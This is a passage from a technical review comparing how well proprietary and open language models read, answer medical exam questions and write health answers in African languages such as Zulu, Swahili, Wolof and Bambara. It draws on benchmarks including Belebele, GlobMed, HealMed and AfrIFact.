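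The fault is probably in how the software collected or marked the models' answers. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, the average score in African languages rose on five of the seven tasks but fell on Belebele and a knowledge exam, the only two tasks in which the model picks one of four lettered options. On AfroBench's reading tests, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 53.0% to 24.4%, below chance, when the team put five worked examples in the prompt. Ojo and colleagues ran many of the open models with a standard testing program. They wrote their own software to reach models over the internet and also used it for some open models, possibly including Llama 4.

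*mSTEB* (2025), a collection of speech and text tests in more than 200 languages, also includes Belebele, and Azime and colleagues reprint its averages by region. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 92.6% in the languages of western, northern and southern Europe, which makes a score of only 63.0% in English implausible for the same model.

The gaps for proprietary models in the table are therefore too small to trust. If the fault removed the same share of a model's correct answers in every language, dividing its African average by its English score would cancel the effect. GPT-4.1's African average is 88% of its English score and GPT-4o's is 83%, so on that assumption the newer model did modestly better relative to English. The assumption is generous, though, because a model could easily give more badly formatted replies in one language than in another.

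The regional averages are more believable. For African languages, they were 60.6% for Gemma 3 27B, 70.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 77.0% for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The May version of GPT-4o averaged a similar 76.0% over the eleven languages. Africa was the lowest-scoring region for all three models. South Asia, which also has many low-resource languages, was 18.0 points ahead of Africa for Gemma 3 but only 7.7 points ahead for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o figures may be slightly low, since its western European average of 87.2% was below Gemma 3's 90.3%.

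### Open models since Llama 3

Llama 3 70B was 43 points behind GPT-4o in Zulu. Open models have since closed much of that gap. The clearest comparison is between Google's Gemma 2 27B and Gemma 3 27B, which are the same size and both scored 93.4% in English on AfroBench-Lite. The average score in the African languages rose from 52.1% for Gemma 2 to 62.4% for Gemma 3, which narrowed the gap with English by 10.3 points.

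*AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail by language. The paper is mainly about the effects of further training on African text, but it also reports baseline scores for the unmodified models. The table compares some of these scores with Llama 3 70B's 2024 scores for the eight languages that both studies cover. Qwen is a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and 4B, 12B and 14B give the number of parameters in billions.

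| % correct on Belebele | Llama 3 70B (tested 2024) | Qwen 3 4B (tested 2026) | Qwen 3.5 4B (tested 2026) | Qwen 3 14B (tested 2026) | Gemma 3 12B (tested 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 94.6 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 94.6 | 92.5 |
| Afrikaans | 84.8 | 83.6 | 87.3 | 90.8 | 90.7 |
| Amharic | 35.1 | 44.8 | 60.7 | 55.4 | 77.0 |
| Shona | 38.1 | 38.0 | 50.4 | 43.9 | 71.0 |
| Zulu | 36.7 | 34.5 | 52.2 | 45.4 | 68.5 |
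| Xhosa | 36.8 | 33.0 | 52.6 | 44.2 | 67.8 |
| Sesotho | 35.9 | 31.8 | 47.3 | 43.7 | 64.9 |
| Igbo | 35.9 | 31.4 | 48.5 | 39.3 | 55.8 |
| Setswana | 36.4 | 33.2 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 55.7 |
| Mean of the 8 African languages | 42.5 | 41.3 | 56.0 | 50.5 | 68.9 |
| Gap with English (points) | 52.1 | 49.0 | 36.8 | 44.1 | 23.6 |

Yu and colleagues tested versions of the models that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so they put five worked examples in each prompt. Alhanai and colleagues gave none. On AfroBench's reading tests, five examples raised Gemma 2 27B from 53.6% to 58.3% and GPT-4o from 69.1% to 71.9%. Gains of that size are small compared with the 32-point gap between Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3 70B in Zulu.

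Gemma 3 12B, with about a sixth of Llama 3 70B's parameters, has a 23.6-point gap with English across these eight languages. In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo's gap was 22.0 points and GPT-4o's was 15.4. The best open models have thus roughly caught up with the leading models of April 2024. Over 19 African languages, including Afrikaans and two Arabic dialects, Yu and colleagues report an average score of 74.8% for the larger Gemma 3 27B and 68.8% for the 12B model. In Amharic, Gemma 3 12B is within about a point of GPT-4o's 2024 score, but in Setswana and Igbo it is still 15 to 21 points behind.

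A model's size matters less than which languages it has learned. Qwen 3 4B and Qwen 3.5 4B have the same number of parameters and, according to Yu and colleagues, the same architecture, but Qwen 3.5 4B officially supports many more languages. It scores only 2.5 points higher in English, compared with 17.7 points higher in Zulu and 19.7 in Xhosa. Its average score in the African languages is also higher than that of Qwen 3 14B, which has more than three times as many parameters.

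Open models are also more sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Across the five prompts that Ojo and colleagues tried, GPT-4o's reading scores had a margin of ± 3.2 points, while Gemma 2 27B's had a margin of ± 28.8. The published scores come from the best prompt, so a service that uses an open model with an untested prompt may get much worse results.

Results in the lowest-scoring languages have barely improved. In Wolof, a major language of Senegal, Gemma 3 12B scored 32.4%, Qwen 3 14B 33.8% and Qwen 3.5 4B 36.2%. Gemma 3 scored 60.2 points lower in Wolof than in English, a gap about as wide as GPT-4o's for Bambara in 2024. Such languages lower the averages. Gemma 3 12B averaged 68.8% over 19 languages and 61.6% over the 14 in AfroBench-Lite, which include Wolof, Lingala and Luganda but not Afrikaans or the Arabic dialects.

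### GPT-5.2 and fact-checking

*AfrIFact* (2026), a test of fact-checking in African languages, includes a newer frontier model. In one part of the test, the model receives a claim and a passage of evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim. This resembles reading comprehension because the model is given the information it needs. Each model has two scores in each language, so the figures here are ranges.

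| Claims with evidence supplied | English | Amharic | Shona | Igbo | Zulu | Mean of 10 African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 98–99 | 89–90 | 83–85 | 84–87 | 82–84 | 82–83 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83–86 | 62–65 | 51–64 | 58–61 | 54–57 | 52–57 |

The average gap between English and African languages is about 16 points for GPT-5.2 and about 30 for Gemma 3 12B, so the difference between frontier and open models is still large. GPT-5.2's gap for Zulu is also about 16 points, almost the same as GPT-4o's on Belebele two years earlier, but the tests are too different to conclude that there has been no progress.

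*AfrIFact* is a poor substitute for Belebele for two reasons. First, GPT-5.2 averaged about 80 in the African languages and 98 in English even when it judged the claims without any evidence, so much of its success came from what it already knew or could guess. Second, its lowest score among the ten African languages was in Swahili, at 71 to 73, although Swahili is usually one of the easiest African languages for these models. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scores 86.2% in Swahili on Belebele, second only to Afrikaans among the African languages. The Swahili claims in *AfrIFact* were probably harder than the others, and if so, the differences between languages aren't true capability gaps.

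Claude Fable 5.2 scored nearly the same in Yoruba and English on a translated knowledge exam, which it couldn't have done without understanding nearly all of the Yoruba questions. This is indirect evidence of how well current frontier models read African languages. Yoruba is one of the harder languages for open models. Gemma 3 12B scored 50.4% on Belebele in Yoruba, lower than in any of the eight African languages in the table above. Fable 5.2 therefore probably doesn't read Zulu, Xhosa or Amharic much worse than Yoruba. However, short exam questions are easier to follow than passages, and the result may not extend to Bambara, which has far less in common with the languages that models handle well.

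### Languages without a recent score

Neither AfroBench-Lite nor the tables of Yu and colleagues include Bambara, Sepedi or Tsonga, so the 2024 scores are the ones to use for these three languages. Judging by the progress in related languages, GPT-4o's 77.2% in Sepedi and 76.8% in Tsonga are probably well below what a frontier model would score now. There is no comparable evidence for Bambara, where the 38.3% score could be nearly unchanged, as Wolof scores suggest for open models, or could have risen as steeply as Amharic's did between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

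Afrikaans and Setswana have recent scores for open models only. Amharic, Igbo, Shona and Zulu also have GPT-5.2 fact-checking results. Xhosa and Sesotho have no frontier-model results later than the AfroBench-Lite average.

Cost explains part of the delay. Ojo and colleagues spent about $2,500 on each of the two proprietary models they ran through the full AfroBench. Testing a current frontier model on Belebele in Bambara alone would cost much less. If each question and its passage take 600 tokens, the 900 questions come to 540,000 tokens, which GPT-6 Astra would read for $5.40 at its listed price. Long written reasoning before each answer would add to the cost, but the test would still be cheap.

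## Medical knowledge in exam questions

In 2024 GPT-4o answered 89.8% of MMLU's clinical knowledge questions correctly in English, 87.2% in Afrikaans, 79.6% in Zulu and 40.0% in Bambara. Llama 3 70B answered 82.3% correctly in English and 39.2% in Zulu. Unlike Belebele, these questions test medical knowledge as well as understanding of the language.

### The 2024 scores

The table gives GPT-4o's scores on all three medical sections that Alhanai and colleagues used. The fourth column of figures pools the 604 questions, so its scores are less affected by chance than those for any one section. Each gap with English in that column has a margin of error of about 5 points.

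| % correct, five-shot, 2024 | GPT-4o, clinical knowledge | GPT-4o, college medicine | GPT-4o, virology | GPT-4o, all 604 questions | Llama 3 70B, clinical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.8 | 84.4 | 60.2 | 80.1 | 82.3 |
| Afrikaans | 87.2 | 84.4 | 55.4 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| Shona | 80.4 | 76.9 | 53.0 | 71.9 | 43.4 |
| Xhosa | 78.5 | 78.0 | 50.6 | 70.7 | 38.5 |
| Zulu | 79.6 | 72.8 | 51.2 | 69.9 | 39.2 |
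| Sepedi | 72.5 | 66.5 | 50.0 | 64.6 | 37.0 |
| Amharic | 70.6 | 67.1 | 51.2 | 64.2 | 33.6 |
| Setswana | 71.3 | 63.6 | 48.8 | 62.9 | 39.2 |
| Sesotho | 69.4 | 67.1 | 47.6 | 62.7 | 43.8 |
| Tsonga | 64.5 | 60.1 | 45.8 | 58.1 | 34.0 |
| Igbo | 63.0 | 58.4 | 44.0 | 56.5 | 33.6 |
| Bambara | 40.0 | 38.2 | 32.5 | 37.4 | 32.5 |
| Mean of the 11 African languages | 70.6 | 66.6 | 48.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |

The languages rank in roughly the same order as in reading, with Afrikaans first and Bambara last, but similar reading scores do not always mean similar medical scores. GPT-4o read Zulu and Sesotho about equally well (79.7% and 80.0% on Belebele), yet its medical score was 7 points lower in Sesotho, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. GPT-4o may have been trained on less medical writing in Sesotho than in Zulu. The translations could also differ in quality, since the Gates Foundation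 supplied most of the Zulu medical questions and a commercial firm translated the Sesotho ones. However, the same firm translated the Shona questions, and GPT-4o did better in Shona than in Zulu.

Llama 3 70B scored 39.2% in Zulu, or about 19% after correction for guessing, compared with 76% in English. Since the model could hardly read Zulu passages, its Zulu score is a poor measure of its medical knowledge. Aya 101 read Amharic better than GPT-4 Turbo did, but it answered only 38.9% of the clinical knowledge questions correctly in Amharic and 45.3% in English. Its low Amharic score therefore seems to be due more to weak medical knowledge than to poor reading.

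For OpenAI's models, the gap between English and the average African language on clinical knowledge narrowed from 35.5 points with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 23.5 with GPT-4 Turbo and 19.2 with GPT-4o, even though the English score also rose.

### Fifty-six models on six medical tests

Yang, Li and colleagues made a much larger comparison in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026). They ran 56 models on GlobMed, their collection of six medical datasets in 12 languages, four of them African (Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu). Each model answered all 9,670 questions five times in every language, producing more than 32 million answers. Unlike Alhanai and colleagues, Yang, Li and colleagues wrote the instructions in the language of the test, so a model would also lose marks if it could not follow a Zulu instruction.

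Four of the datasets are multiple-choice exams. HeadQA comes from exams for specialised posts in the Spanish health system, MedExpQA from Spanish exams for doctors, and MedQA from medical board exams in the United States, mainland China and Taiwan. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU with more answer options. The other two, BioNLI and MedNLI, test natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. MedNLI also allows "neither" as an answer.

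Yang and colleagues used Claude models to draft, criticise and revise every translation in three separate passes. The software also looked up medical terms in a dictionary of about 350,000 entries, but it covers no African language. Medical experts then rated 300 translated items in each of six languages, including Swahili and Yoruba but not Zulu or Wolof.

Averaged over all six datasets and 12 languages, the best proprietary models were Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash (77.3%) and OpenAI's o4-mini (77.2%). The best open models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (74.7%) and DeepSeek-R1 (74.6%), were close behind.

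These averages are a poor guide to the gap, partly because they include BioNLI, whose scores are hard to interpret. BioNLI has only two possible answers, so random guessing should score about 50%. Yet GPT-4o scored 45% in English and 16% in Wolof, while the small model Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 50% in English and 71% in Yoruba. Llama 3.3 70B also did better in Wolof (69%) than in English (58%). These higher scores don't show that the models understand Yoruba or Wolof better than English. If one answer is correct more often than the other, a model that barely understands the text but keeps choosing that answer can outscore one that reads carefully and makes mistakes. Any average that includes BioNLI can therefore hide part of a language gap.

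HeadQA allows a clearer comparison between languages. Its scores differ by multiples of about 0.045 points, which implies about 2,200 questions, so a 3-point difference between languages is unlikely to be chance. The table shows one of the five runs. A model's score in one language usually varied by about a point or less between runs, though o4-mini's Wolof score varied by two points.

| % correct on HeadQA | Type | English | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
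|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | proprietary | 88.6 | 88.1 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 78.0 |
| o4-mini (2025) | proprietary | 90.1 | 86.4 | 82.7 | 76.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning (2025) | proprietary | 90.5 | 86.6 | 78.8 | 71.8 | 57.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | proprietary | 89.6 | 80.8 | 75.4 | 71.0 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | proprietary | 87.7 | 83.8 | 73.9 | 61.1 | 36.8 |
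| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | open | 89.7 | 84.9 | 77.6 | 69.8 | 65.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | open | 87.9 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 67.9 | 52.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (2025) | open | 89.3 | 84.1 | 77.4 | 69.1 | 54.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B (2025) | open | 82.2 | 70.4 | 62.2 | 53.3 | 24.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | open | 86.2 | 72.8 | 51.2 | 48.3 | 41.8 |

Eight of the ten models scored between 87% and 91% in English, so an English exam hardly distinguishes them. In Wolof, the same eight scored between 37% and 78%. GPT-4o scored 13.7 points lower in Zulu than in English, close to its gap of 10 to 12 points on clinical knowledge and college medicine in 2024. A year later, the gap was 5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

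The most surprising result is in Wolof, where Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 78% of the medical questions correctly, although open models were still close to chance when reading Wolof passages. Scores in a language can apparently rise from near chance to respectable within about a year, so it is plausible that scores in Bambara have improved too. The Wolof result needs some caution because no medical expert rated a sample of the translations, and a model may read Wolof written by another model more accurately than Wolof written by people.

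The open models DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Maverick scored about 12 points lower in Zulu than in English, as did GPT-5, although Yang and colleagues ran GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting.

Reasoning helped most in the languages where models were weakest. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, while DeepSeek-V3 answers directly. On HeadQA, both scored between 89% and 90% in English, but DeepSeek-R1 was ahead by 8.8 points in Swahili, 11.2 in Yoruba, 13.4 in Zulu and 14.4 in Wolof. Reasoning did not help Alibaba's small Qwen3 8B in Zulu, a language it could scarcely read. It scored about 12% with or without reasoning, which is worse than guessing.

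### Zulu and Swahili scores in 2026

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built *HealMed*, a smaller and more carefully checked test than GlobMed, from 1,000 English items in nine datasets, including the six above. It covers English, German, Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, Chinese, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The translations started from GlobMed's machine translations, except for the Thai ones, which Chen, Gao and colleagues produced with GPT-5.5.

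Two medical experts fluent in both languages then reviewed every translated item. The first rated the translation and corrected it as needed. The second rated it independently, checked the corrections and fixed any remaining errors. Twenty-three physicians and other medical experts took part over two years, and none of them lists an affiliation with an African institution. The reviewers changed only about 1% of the words in Zulu and 2% in Swahili.

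Of the 1,000 items in each language, 600 have fixed answers, with 75 from each of the four multiple-choice exams and 150 from each of the two inference tests. The remaining 400 require free-text answers, and scores on these also fell most in Swahili and Zulu.

Chen and colleagues tested 14 models on the fixed-answer questions, with no worked examples and with instructions in the language of the test. Their main measure is the "resource gap", the average score in six higher-resource languages minus the average in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The five proprietary models had gaps of only 1.9 to 5.5 points.

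Those figures include Thai and would be worse for African languages alone. On average, the models scored 5.9 points lower in Thai than in English, about the same drop as in Japanese or Chinese, but 15.4 points lower in Swahili and 28.9 points lower in Zulu. Among the proprietary models, Claude Sonnet 5 had the widest resource gap, at 5.5 points, and scored 13.2 points lower in Zulu than in English. GPT-5.4 had the narrowest, at 1.9 points, and scored 5.7 points lower in Zulu.

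The table gives each model's average over the six datasets, calculated from the scores Chen and colleagues published for each one. Each dataset counts equally.

| Model (release) | Type | English | Swahili | Zulu | Swahili gap (points) | Zulu gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | proprietary | 84.2 | 82.7 | 78.6 | 1.6 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | proprietary | 88.7 | 84.8 | 80.9 | 3.9 | 7.8 |
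| o4-mini (April 2025) | proprietary | 87.4 | 82.3 | 77.6 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) | proprietary | 88.8 | 84.7 | 78.6 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | proprietary | 85.8 | 82.1 | 72.6 | 3.7 | 13.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B (March 2025) | open | 70.8 | 61.3 | 49.8 | 9.4 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | open | 77.4 | 58.9 | 47.6 | 18.6 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) | open | 78.6 | 63.2 | 36.4 | 15.3 | 42.1 |
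| Qwen3 32B (April 2025) | open | 67.4 | 37.0 | 17.4 | 30.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B (September 2024) | open | 77.0 | 45.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning first (April 2025) | open | 81.8 | 65.6 | 30.3 | 16.2 | 51.4 |
| MedGemma 27B (May 2025) | open, medical | 76.9 | 60.7 | 41.0 | 16.2 | 35.9 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 72B (December 2024) | open, medical | 80.7 | 56.9 | 43.9 | 23.8 | 36.8 |
| MediPhi (February 2025) | open, medical | 65.7 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 35.7 | 39.1 |

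The 14 models lost an average of 28.9 points in Zulu, but only DeepSeek-V3's loss was close to that. The five proprietary models lost 9.4 points on average and the other nine lost 39.7, so the overall average mostly reflects how many models of each kind Chen and colleagues included.

Their choice of models also exaggerates the difference between proprietary and open models. Every open model on the list came out in May 2025 or earlier, while four of the five proprietary ones came out between December 2025 and June 2026. The list omits DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick, the three open models that Yang and colleagues found strongest. On HeadQA these three scored about 77% in Zulu, roughly level with GPT-5. Overall, the results suggest that the best open models of 2025 were somewhat behind the proprietary ones in Zulu, and that many popular older ones are of little use in the language.

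All five proprietary models scored lower in Swahili and Zulu than in English, and all five lost more in Zulu than in Swahili. With 600 questions, the margin of error on each gap is about 4 points, so GPT-5.4's 1.6-point loss in Swahili could be chance, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could easily swap places in Zulu on another set of questions. Newer models did not always have smaller gaps. Claude Sonnet 5 is 14 months newer than o4-mini and scored 5 points lower than it in Zulu.

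Some of the lowest scores are too low to be explained by ignorance of medicine. Qwen3 32B, answering directly, got 14 of the 300 multiple-choice questions right in Zulu, while guessing would have got at least 50. The model must often have replied with something other than a valid letter, perhaps because it didn't understand the Zulu instruction to give one. It scored 55% in Zulu on BioNLI, about what a coin toss would get, and this raised its average. Without the two inference tests, its Zulu score would be 4.7% instead of 17.4%.

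The newest models in *HealMed* came out in mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Since Fable 5.2 has almost closed the gap between English and Yoruba on a general knowledge exam, its gap between English and Zulu on medical questions is probably smaller than Opus 4.8's 10 points.

### Medically specialised models

Several teams have tried to improve open models' medical knowledge by training them further on medical text or questions. Google made MedGemma from Gemma 3, for example, and HuatuoGPT-o1 has versions based on Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. These models often beat the ones they started from in English, but the results in African languages are mixed, and none of the models comes close to its English score.

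Yang and colleagues compared medical models with their general counterparts. The table lists the HeadQA scores of four such pairs, with the general model's score first.

| % correct on HeadQA, general → medical | English | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B → MedGemma 27B | 82.2 → 86.4 | 70.4 → 77.5 | 62.2 → 65.0 | 53.3 → 51.1 | 24.1 → 17.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B → HuatuoGPT-o1 70B | 85.8 → 85.4 | 70.7 → 74.8 | 49.1 → 56.5 | 44.7 → 49.5 | 40.7 → 43.1 |
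| Qwen2.5 72B → HuatuoGPT-o1 72B | 85.6 → 85.3 | 55.2 → 62.3 | 43.9 → 29.4 | 41.1 → 43.2 | 43.8 → 43.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B → OpenBioLLM 70B | 85.8 → 72.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 | 49.1 → 23.6 | 44.7 → 11.7 | 40.7 → 9.6 |

Among the medical models, MedGemma improved most consistently on its general counterpart, Gemma 3. Averaged over all six datasets, it beat Gemma 3 in all 12 languages and raised the overall score from 58.8% to 64.8%. On HeadQA, it did better in English, Swahili and Zulu but worse in Yoruba and Wolof. Of the two HuatuoGPT models, which came from the same developers, one improved in Zulu and the other got worse. OpenBioLLM did much worse than its general counterpart in every language, losing 14 points in English and 40 in Swahili, and several smaller medical models also did worse than theirs.

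The models rank differently on the expert-reviewed questions. MedGemma scored 6 points higher than Gemma 3 in English, level with it in Swahili and 9 points lower in Zulu, so the gap between English and Zulu was 36 points for MedGemma and 21 for Gemma 3. In Zulu, HuatuoGPT-o1 72B scored 18 points higher than Qwen2.5 on these questions, whereas Yang and colleagues found that it scored 15 points lower on HeadQA.

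MedGemma answered 65% of the Zulu HeadQA questions correctly in GlobMed but only 40% in HealMed. Qwen2.5 72B scored 44% in GlobMed and 9% in HealMed. HealMed has only 75 of the HeadQA questions, but chance could not plausibly explain differences of 25 and 35 points, even with so few questions. The translation is also unlikely to be responsible, since the reviewers changed few Zulu words. That leaves mainly the wording of the prompt and the way each team ran the models. Open models like these seem to handle Zulu so unreliably that a different instruction can decide whether they return a usable answer. A clinic that chose one of them based on a published Zulu score would be taking a considerable risk.

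One likely reason medical training does not close the gap is that medical text is especially scarce in low-resource languages, as Yang and colleagues point out. A developer who gathers more of it will therefore mostly gather it in English and other large languages, and the model learns more medicine without getting better at reading Zulu. MedGemma's gains on HeadQA fit this explanation. They were 4 points in English, 3 in Zulu, and 7 in Swahili, which Gemma 3 already read fairly well.

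Further training can also weaken abilities a model already had. It adjusts the same parameters that hold the model's knowledge of languages, so the model's Swahili can get worse if the new text contains none. This is probably part of the reason OpenBioLLM's performance fell about three times as much in Swahili as in English.

Chen and colleagues examined 15 of HuatuoGPT-o1's free-text answers in each of Chinese, Japanese and Thai. When the model wrote out its reasoning, it always used mainly Chinese for Chinese questions and usually used Japanese for Japanese questions. For Thai questions it reasoned in English every time, even when the final answer was in Thai. They did not examine Swahili or Zulu, but a model that falls back on English for Thai very likely does the same for Zulu. Its medical reasoning would then depend on how well it had first understood the Zulu question.

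Training models on medical questions in African languages looks more promising. Yang and colleagues further trained four small models on GlobMed's training questions in all 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. The average score across languages and datasets rose from 42.0% to 57.3% for the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma and from 43.8% to 62.2% for Qwen3 4B. Some scores in low-resource languages more than tripled.

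The models did improve on the test, but they probably learned less medicine than those gains suggest. The training and test questions came from the same datasets and went through the same translation process, so the models were trained on questions much like those in the test. Many of the starting scores were also very low. Qwen3 4B had scored 3% in Wolof on BioNLI, which has two possible answers, so learning to reply with a valid letter would alone have multiplied its score. The trained version of MedGemma scored slightly lower on HeadQA than the original. Hospitals cannot download the improved models, because part of the training data came from restricted patient records and Yang and colleagues are not allowed to release the parameters.

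The general proprietary models did far better in Zulu than any of the three medical models. Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.9% on the expert-reviewed questions, and the best medical model scored 43.9%.

### Checking health claims

An exam for doctors contains many questions that patients would never ask. The health half of *AfrIFact*, the fact-checking test in ten African languages, is closer to everyday use. Its claims cover topics such as disease outbreaks, and the model may also answer that there is not enough evidence to decide.

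The team started with articles from the World Health Organization's website, many of which human translators had already put into five African languages. They kept 93 that were culturally relevant and unlikely to go out of date, and had translators put these into five more. For each article, annotators wrote supported, refuted and undecidable claims in English, 848 in total, using questions generated by GPT-4.1 to focus on the important points. Three annotators labelled each claim and agreed well beyond chance. Native speakers then translated the claims into Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu.

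The health claims are the same in every language, so scores can be compared directly across languages. Scores on the other half of the collection, which covers culture and news, can't be compared this way because annotators wrote separate claims in each language. The health claims are also close to what African health services deal with, as the team chose common diseases, recurrent outbreaks and public health concerns.

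The closest parallel to an exam is judging *AfrIFact* claims without evidence, where GPT-5.2 had a gap of about 18 points. That is larger than GPT-5.4's loss of 5.7 points in Zulu on the expert-reviewed exam questions, but the *AfrIFact* average includes Wolof, Twi and Oromo, in which models perform much worse than in Zulu.

Smaller models improved a great deal when the prompt included one worked example of each kind of answer. The accuracy of AfriqueQwen 14B, a model further pre-trained on African text, rose by up to 43%. Three examples can't teach a model much about malaria or cholera, so they must have helped by clarifying the task. Fine-tuning on the fact-checking task raised accuracy by up to 26%.

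The collection also tests how well search models find the text needed to judge a claim, a step that chatbots depend on when they look up sources before answering. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a model ranks the relevant text nearer the top of its results. On the health material, a general multilingual search model (multilingual-e5-large-instruct) scored 0.229 in English and averaged 0.113 in the African languages. AfriE5, a version built for African languages, did much better, scoring 0.298 in English and averaging 0.222 in the African languages. It still often misses the passage a health worker would need, and it does worst in Yoruba and Wolof. Health documents were harder to find than those on culture and news.

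Zulu is the only one of the eleven languages in the 2024 comparison that also appears in GlobMed and *HealMed*. The health claims cover three more, Amharic, Igbo and Shona. For medical questions in Xhosa, Sesotho, Sepedi, Setswana, Tsonga and Bambara, GPT-4o's 2024 results are still the best guide. Those results probably understate how well current models do in the Bantu languages, because newer models have improved so much in Zulu.

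## Whether the answers can be relied on in use

Exam questions give a model a short list of answers, but a patient who asks a chatbot about a fever gets a written reply, which may leave out the important part, use the wrong medical word or recommend the wrong drug. Even a model that is often wrong can be useful if its confidence shows which answers to trust, because a health service can then pass the doubtful ones to a nurse. Most open models write much worse answers in African languages than in English, and their confidence is a much poorer guide to which answers are right. The few frontier models that researchers have tested write nearly as well in African languages as in English.

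### Written medical answers

Half of the 400 free-text questions in *HealMed*, the expert-reviewed medical test, are questions that consumers sent to the US National Library of Medicine. Specialists wrote the other half, which includes topics as far from medicine as the effects of quinoa and spirulina in fish feed. The team collected answers from ten models and had another model, GPT-5.5, mark each answer from 1 to 5 on completeness, agreement with a reference answer, agreement with medical consensus, clinical appropriateness and safety. The overall score is the average of the five marks.

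The share of answers that scored below 3 was 10.3% in English, 22.8% in Thai, 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. Language was the main problem. GPT-5.5 flagged wrong or misleading medical terms in 64.2% of the Zulu answers and 50.0% of the Swahili ones, wording poor enough to obscure the meaning in 52.7% and 39.6%, and the wrong language or a confusing mixture of languages in 30.9% and 17.0%. On safety, 22.5% of the Zulu answers and 16.6% of the Swahili ones scored 2 or less, which means a real risk of at least moderate harm.

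These percentages pool all ten models, eight of which are open models released between September 2024 and May 2025. The table gives each model's average over the three sets of questions, weighted equally.

| Mean score out of 5 | Type | English | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | proprietary | 4.10 | 4.30 | 4.23 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | proprietary | 3.74 | 3.83 | 3.98 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | open | 4.31 | 3.52 | 3.33 |
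| Gemma 3 27B | open | 3.90 | 3.33 | 3.06 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | open | 4.04 | 3.19 | 2.11 |
| Qwen3 32B, reasoning first | open | 4.15 | 2.40 | 2.06 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | open | 4.14 | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| MedGemma 27B | open, medical | 3.90 | 3.47 | 2.95 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 72B | open, medical | 4.06 | 2.70 | 2.17 |
| MediPhi | open, medical | 3.86 | 1.89 | 1.78 |

The English scores do not predict the Zulu scores well. Gemini 3 Flash has the lowest English score of the ten models and the second-highest Zulu score, while DeepSeek-V3 ranks first in English but scores almost a full point lower in Zulu. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash even scored slightly higher in Zulu than in English, although both scored 6 to 8 points lower in Zulu on the exam questions. Their medical knowledge is unlikely to be better in Zulu, so GPT-5.5 probably grades answers in the two languages by somewhat different standards.

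Outright refusals were rare. GPT-4o, which the team tested separately for refusals, declined 8 of the 400 Zulu questions, 6 of the Swahili ones and none in English. GPT-5.4, o4-mini and Gemini 3 Flash declined none in any of the three languages.

### Who marks the answers

*HealMed* compared GPT-5.5's scores with those of medical experts on 45 answers in each of Chinese, Japanese and Thai. In Thai, the average scores were almost identical. In Japanese, GPT-5.5 scored answers 0.76 points lower than the experts on average, and only 64.4% of its scores were within a point of theirs. *HealMed* did not make this comparison for Swahili or Zulu.

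Other evidence on AI judges in African languages is mixed. Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared five AI judges with six clinicians in marking answers to questions from Rwandan health workers. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the clinicians on only four of eleven criteria. Three of the five judges gave marks further from the clinicians' in Kinyarwanda, a Bantu language like Zulu, than in English. GPT-5 was already harsher than the clinicians in English and was harsher still in Kinyarwanda, but only by about 0.12 points.

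An error of that size could not produce the 1.26 points that the ten models lost on average in Zulu. GPT-5.5 also gave high marks to Zulu answers from two models, so it does not mark answers down just for being in Zulu. The bigger concern is that it may miss medical mistakes in fluent Zulu, which would make those two models' scores too high.

A small trial by Yang and colleagues shows how much scores can depend on who marks the answers. They translated 30 items from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations, into five languages and collected answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. GPT-5.5 marked the English answers, and two medical experts marked the answers in each of the other languages. Gemini averaged 0.68 out of 1 in Swahili and 0.44 in English, a gap that reflects the markers more than the model. Among the languages that experts marked, Gemini scored about the same in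 Yoruba (0.54) as in French (0.52), and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.66 in both Swahili and French. Each language had different experts and only 30 items, so the trial could not reliably detect small gaps.

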